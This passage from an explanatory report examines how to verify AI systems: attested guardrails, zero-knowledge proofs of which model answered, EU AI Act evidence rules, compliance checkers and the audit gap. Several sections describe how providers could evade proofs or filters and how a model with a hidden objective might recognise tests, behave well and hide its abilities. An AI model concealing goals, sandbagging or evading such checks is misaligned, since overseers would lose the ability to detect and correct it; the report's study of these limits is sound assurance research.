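4. The user checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of the published code, and compares the other hash with the conversation.

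The checks caught every simulated attack, including changes to the guardrail's code and to the reply. Running in the environment made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and each signed report took about a tenth of a second.

The hourly price of the machine rose 18.5-fold, from about 1 cent to 19 cents. This compares a very small machine with the larger one the environment needed, so a company that already rents a larger machine would see a smaller increase. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that when the model itself runs in such an environment on a graphics processor, the slowdown is large for small workloads and shrinks as they grow.

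In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the agent's model and the content-safety model ran on outside services. The signed report therefore showed that the program had called those services, but not which models those services had run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use cryptography to prove which model generated a reply, without relying on trusted hardware. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each reply, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint generated the reply. The proof does not reveal the weights.

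Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second with a 400-billion-parameter model on one high-end graphics processor. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

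Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as handling the same text normally. A provider could prove only the replies that customers choose at random after receiving them. At the lower figure, proving 1% of replies would add about 72% to total processor time. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, 59 random requests for proof would have a 95% chance of exposing this.

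FlashProve is not ready for such use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens and proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Ordinary services use different arithmetic and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the provable version at every token. An honest provider would therefore fail the strict test.

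Faster methods give weaker assurances. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduced the proving time from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by checking only samples of the computation. The sampling method relies on an assumption about how models differ internally, whereas a full proof relies on cryptography.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses sampling, but works with the arithmetic that services use. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times has a negligible chance of escaping detection.

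At that default setting, however, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. A proof already takes 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Valid proofs of unacceptable behaviour

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes. Song excludes the truth of tool outputs, so an agent could receive a false account balance, repeat it to a customer, and still have a valid proof for its reply. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes that AI applications issue a signed explanation with every relevant response. The signature would have a similar limit, showing who issued the explanation but not whether it was true.

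The content filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught 54% of unsafe messages, so the other 46% could carry a valid proof that the filter had checked them. A dishonest developer could get more unsafe messages through by studying the filter's public code and looking for ones it misses. The researchers warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that certifies whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints based on its authorised job. This gives more information about behaviour than certifying the software alone, but the result still depends on the constraints. If the office employer ran its original email rule in trusted hardware, one approval would still cover every file, and each email would carry a valid certificate that the gate had checked it.

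## What laws and auditors accept as evidence

A valid certificate that a gate checked every email may be of little use to a regulator, because the law may require different evidence. The EU AI Act places its most detailed evidence requirements on high-risk systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists examples that include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The lender's system from the earlier examples would therefore be high-risk, but the office agent probably would not, because it only answers customers' letters.

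### What would breach each article

Six articles of the Act matter most for evidence about a high-risk system. Most of their duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Article | Main requirement | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | find and reduce risks throughout the system's life; test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | releasing the system without such tests |
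| 12, record-keeping | the system can log events automatically | a system that cannot keep logs |
| 14, human oversight | people can understand, override and stop the system | a system that nobody can stop |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | an "appropriate" level of each; accuracy declared in the instructions | instructions with no accuracy figures |
| 43, conformity assessment | an assessment before sale, and another after a substantial modification | selling the system without one |
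| 72, monitoring after sale | a plan for collecting and analysing data on performance in use | having no plan |

Every breach in the last column concerns the provider's work or the system's design, so a record of the lender's decisions would show almost none of them.

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a measurable standard. In the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses both, so it could allow a gap of five percentage points between two groups' approval rates, or fifteen, but would have to defend that choice as appropriate. The word "probabilistic" suggests that uncertainty matters, but the article gives no confidence level, so the lender could still report its four-point gap as either a pass or undecided.

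Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, but outsiders can test the accuracy figure that the provider declares in the system's instructions. If the provider declares that the system predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants and an auditor measures 80% on similar applicants, the provider has to explain the difference.

### The two-person rule

Article 14 also contains a rule that a trace can violate. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. This rule has the same form as the office rule:

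G(act(x) → O confirm(x, p) ∧ O confirm(x, q)), for two different people p and q

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not require them to record when each person verified the result or what anyone did about the match.

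Suppose a guard turns a visitor away at 10:00 and two colleagues confirm the match at 10:05. The minimum log would be the same if they had confirmed it at 9:55. Huang's proof about identical records shows that no checker could tell from that log whether the guard broke the rule.

A regulator could argue that the rest of Article 12 requires more. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the logged events must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The times of confirmations are arguably relevant to all three, but the article does not specify this.

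*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs recording only inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Under the two-person rule, for example, even a perfect log of the face-matching software would not show whether the guard waited.

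### Who checks the system

For most standalone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical documentation. No outside body has to test the system before sale. Biometric systems are the only standalone high-risk systems that can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows existing product law.

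Under the amendments, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can later order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant data. This power covers many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it could apply to an agent sold by a large AI developer. A company that has kept only its documentation may then have little evidence of what the agent did.

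### When the duties apply

Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 do not apply yet. Several papers say otherwise, including Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, who give 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the Act's remaining obligations. That was the original date, but the amendments proposed in late 2025 became law on 27 July 2026, six days before it. The official dates are now:

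- 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

These dates apply to the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the main duties of providers and deployers. Articles 43 and 72 are in other parts of the Act and keep the earlier date, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

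A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption depends on the design, but a system's behaviour can change without a redesign. Paul and Nandy's chatbot, for example, invented more answers as the company rebuilt its document collection. If a similar high-risk system were already on the market, its provider could argue that new documents do not change its design.

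Article 50 already requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and this duty is easier to check. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that these providers include companies with their own branded chatbots. For the office agent, the rule is roughly G(reply(c) → O inform(c)) for every customer c, and a complete record of the agent's emails could show a violation. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, and deciding whether it is obvious again takes judgement.

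### Standards that have yet to arrive

The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into specifications that engineers can follow. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider may use other methods but must show that they are good enough.

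In July 2026, Data Protection Report described the standards as still to come. The European Union says it postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late and partly because of delays in setting up national authorities. Companies were meant to have the standards before the requirements took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

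Missing standards also affect who checks some products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

The Commission was going to impose a common template for plans to monitor AI systems after sale. Under the amendments, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit their plans to their own systems, but two lenders might measure different things, which would make their results hard to compare.

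ETSI, one of the official European standards bodies, has published a specification for continuous assessment, TS 104 008. An organisation following it translates requirements into measurable quantities, then repeats the measurements while the system is in use, so that a verdict does not rest on a single audit. This suits systems like Paul and Nandy's chatbot, which could pass in January and fail by March. However, a technical specification does not create the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

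### What compliance checkers check

Many companies use online tools to check whether they comply with the Act. Tao and colleagues found 45 such tools and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular, based on the Act's final text, and could actually assess compliance. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as documentation or test results.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

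- emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited
- software that screens job applications, which is high-risk
- a shop's chatbot, which has transparency duties
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- a spam filter, which carries minimal risk
- a model used only for research, which is outside the Act

They answered each questionnaire for each scenario, which produced 48 reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered.

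| Subject | Articles | Tools that cover each article, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| prohibited uses and high-risk classification | 5, 6 | 10 |
| transparency to the public | 50 | 9 |
| providers' general duties | 16 | 6 |
| risk management, data, documentation, information for deployers, human oversight | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 |
| record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 12, 15 | 4 |
| fundamental-rights assessment; registration | 27, 49 | 3 |

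The figures for Articles 9 to 15 are generous because they count both chatbots, which can discuss an article when a user asks about it. Only one of the 12 tools, COMPL-AI, bases its score on how a model performed in tests.

Tao and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to the kind of evidence needed for each article. A few questions about a system's purpose and users are often enough to classify it, but checking its data, logs, oversight or robustness requires documents and test results, which most questionnaires do not collect. The two technical tools fit this explanation because they cover most of Articles 9 to 15 but do not classify systems. Part of the gap also arises because some tools are meant only to identify a system's risk level.

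Even the classifications can be wrong. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. One questionnaire treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only certain uses by law enforcement. A chatbot running on GPT-4o classified the same system as prohibited, but when it ran on GPT-5 it correctly classified the system as high-risk.

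The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified because the tool lacks facts about the system, but the reports often did not specify which fact was missing. The study gives no overall error rate because the researchers did not determine the correct legal answer for every report, but it supports their advice to use these tools for orientation and not as evidence of compliance.

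### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify toolkit links principles to tests of a system and to questions about how the organisation manages it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) judge that AI Verify matches claims with evidence better than the other governance regimes they studied.

To check a lender against a fairness principle, an auditor could calculate the gap in approval rates between groups and ask who chose that measure and why. An outsider who can run the system on the same data can repeat the calculation. The answer to the question is harder to verify, but it explains how the measure was chosen.

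The toolkit is more concrete than Article 9, which requires tests without supplying them, though someone still has to set the limit. It measures only certain properties, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs, and does not test whether a model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that many laws and frameworks now depend on claims that outsiders cannot verify with the access they have. They call the difference the audit gap and describe it with a five-level scale of access, adapted from earlier work by Stephen Casper and colleagues:

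1. Behavioural: the verifier sends inputs and sees outputs.
2. Outside-the-box: the verifier also sees documentation.
3. Grey-box: the verifier sees some of the model's internal workings, such as its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.
4. White-box: the verifier has the full model, its training data and access to the training process.
5. State-embedded: a state body verifies the system using legal powers.

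For each instrument i, Aᵢ is the level of access assumed for the accepted evidence, and Vᵢ is the level that independent evaluators can usually get. An instrument has a gap if Vᵢ is below Aᵢ. The researchers code an instrument green if it has no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not have at scale.

The colour code covers 21 entries, including laws, voluntary frameworks, a vetoed Californian bill and AI developers' own safety policies. Sixteen are amber, AI Verify is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no code. The three red entries are the AI Act's rules on oversight and conformity assessment, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53), and the vetoed bill that preceded it.

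The coding takes a lot of judgement. Eight of the amber entries, including NIST's framework, are listed as needing only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so they should be green under the stated definition. Seth and Sankarapu coded them amber because they think the instruments also imply claims that behavioural evidence cannot support.

According to the researchers, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. They infer the need to show that a model has no hidden objectives by asking what would have to be true of the model for the report to be meaningful. Someone who reads SB 53 as a disclosure law could accept every fact in their analysis and still find no gap.

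The top of the scale is also doubtful, because "state-embedded" describes who is checking, not how much they can see. A government inspector might see only outputs. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text, so the colours are better read as their assessment than as a measurement.

### Why tests cannot rule out a hidden objective

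Their central argument does not depend on the coding. Suppose one model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it is tested, and another has no such objective. Both produce the same test record, so no method that uses only that record can tell them apart, as in Huang's proof about logs.

Tests can still provide some evidence if concealment is imperfect. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1% of independent tests, the chance that 299 tests all miss it is about 5%. But nobody knows the true rate, and it could be close to zero for a model that recognises tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use, so this is a practical concern.

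They accept that behavioural tests are often sufficient for claims about bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on capability. These claims are about outputs, which the tests measure directly. With enough representative data, the lender can determine whether its approval rates differ by more than five points. This assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A system that recognised a fairness test could hide bias in the same way, though there is less reason to suspect this of an ordinary scoring model.

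### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary tests that some developers already allow before releasing a model:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a property, such as deception, from the model's activations.
- Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input, to see which parts of the model affect its behaviour.
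- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat the developer's analysis on trusted hardware, using minimum thresholds set in advance, and publish the result even if the replication failed.

Some evidence suggests that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, can help detect deception and hidden objectives. In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, that error rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of the tools, because the teams also differed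 in their access to data.

Critics object that methods for inspecting a model's internals are immature. Models can represent many features with overlapping sets of activations, so a probe may detect a pattern that merely accompanies deception. Some of the more ambitious techniques for separating these features have done worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines. A developer could also train a model to produce the expected internal patterns without making it safer.

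The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that internal evidence could be as unreliable as the tests it is meant to supplement, while looking more scientific. They respond by requiring the three methods to agree. This helps if the methods fail for different reasons, but all three could rest on the same mistaken idea of what deception looks like inside the model. Scale is also an obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in trusted hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of analyses is not yet feasible for the largest models.

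Their pilot also would not test the claim that motivates the paper, that a model has no hidden objective. It covers only properties that a verifier can decide using a set of test cases, such as whether a model refuses to help make biological weapons. The pilot would be a useful first step because it could show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence. If they cannot, Seth and Sankarapu recommend that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

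### What outside evaluators can test now

Seth and Sankarapu describe four of the outside organisations that already test some developers' models under voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 advanced models in 2024 and 2025, including their abilities in high-risk areas. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Apollo Research gives models conflicting goals to see whether they deceive, and FAR.AI attacks models' safeguards. All four rely mainly on observing a model's behaviour, though some also get documentation or limited access to its internal workings.

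Such tests can support a claim of low risk without ruling out a hidden objective. If an evaluator finds that a model cannot complete the long series of steps that a particular catastrophe would require, the developer can argue that the model could not cause that catastrophe, whatever its goals. Like the inability argument in the RobotCorp safety case, this argument may fail when the company builds a more capable model. It also assumes that the model did not hide its abilities during the test.
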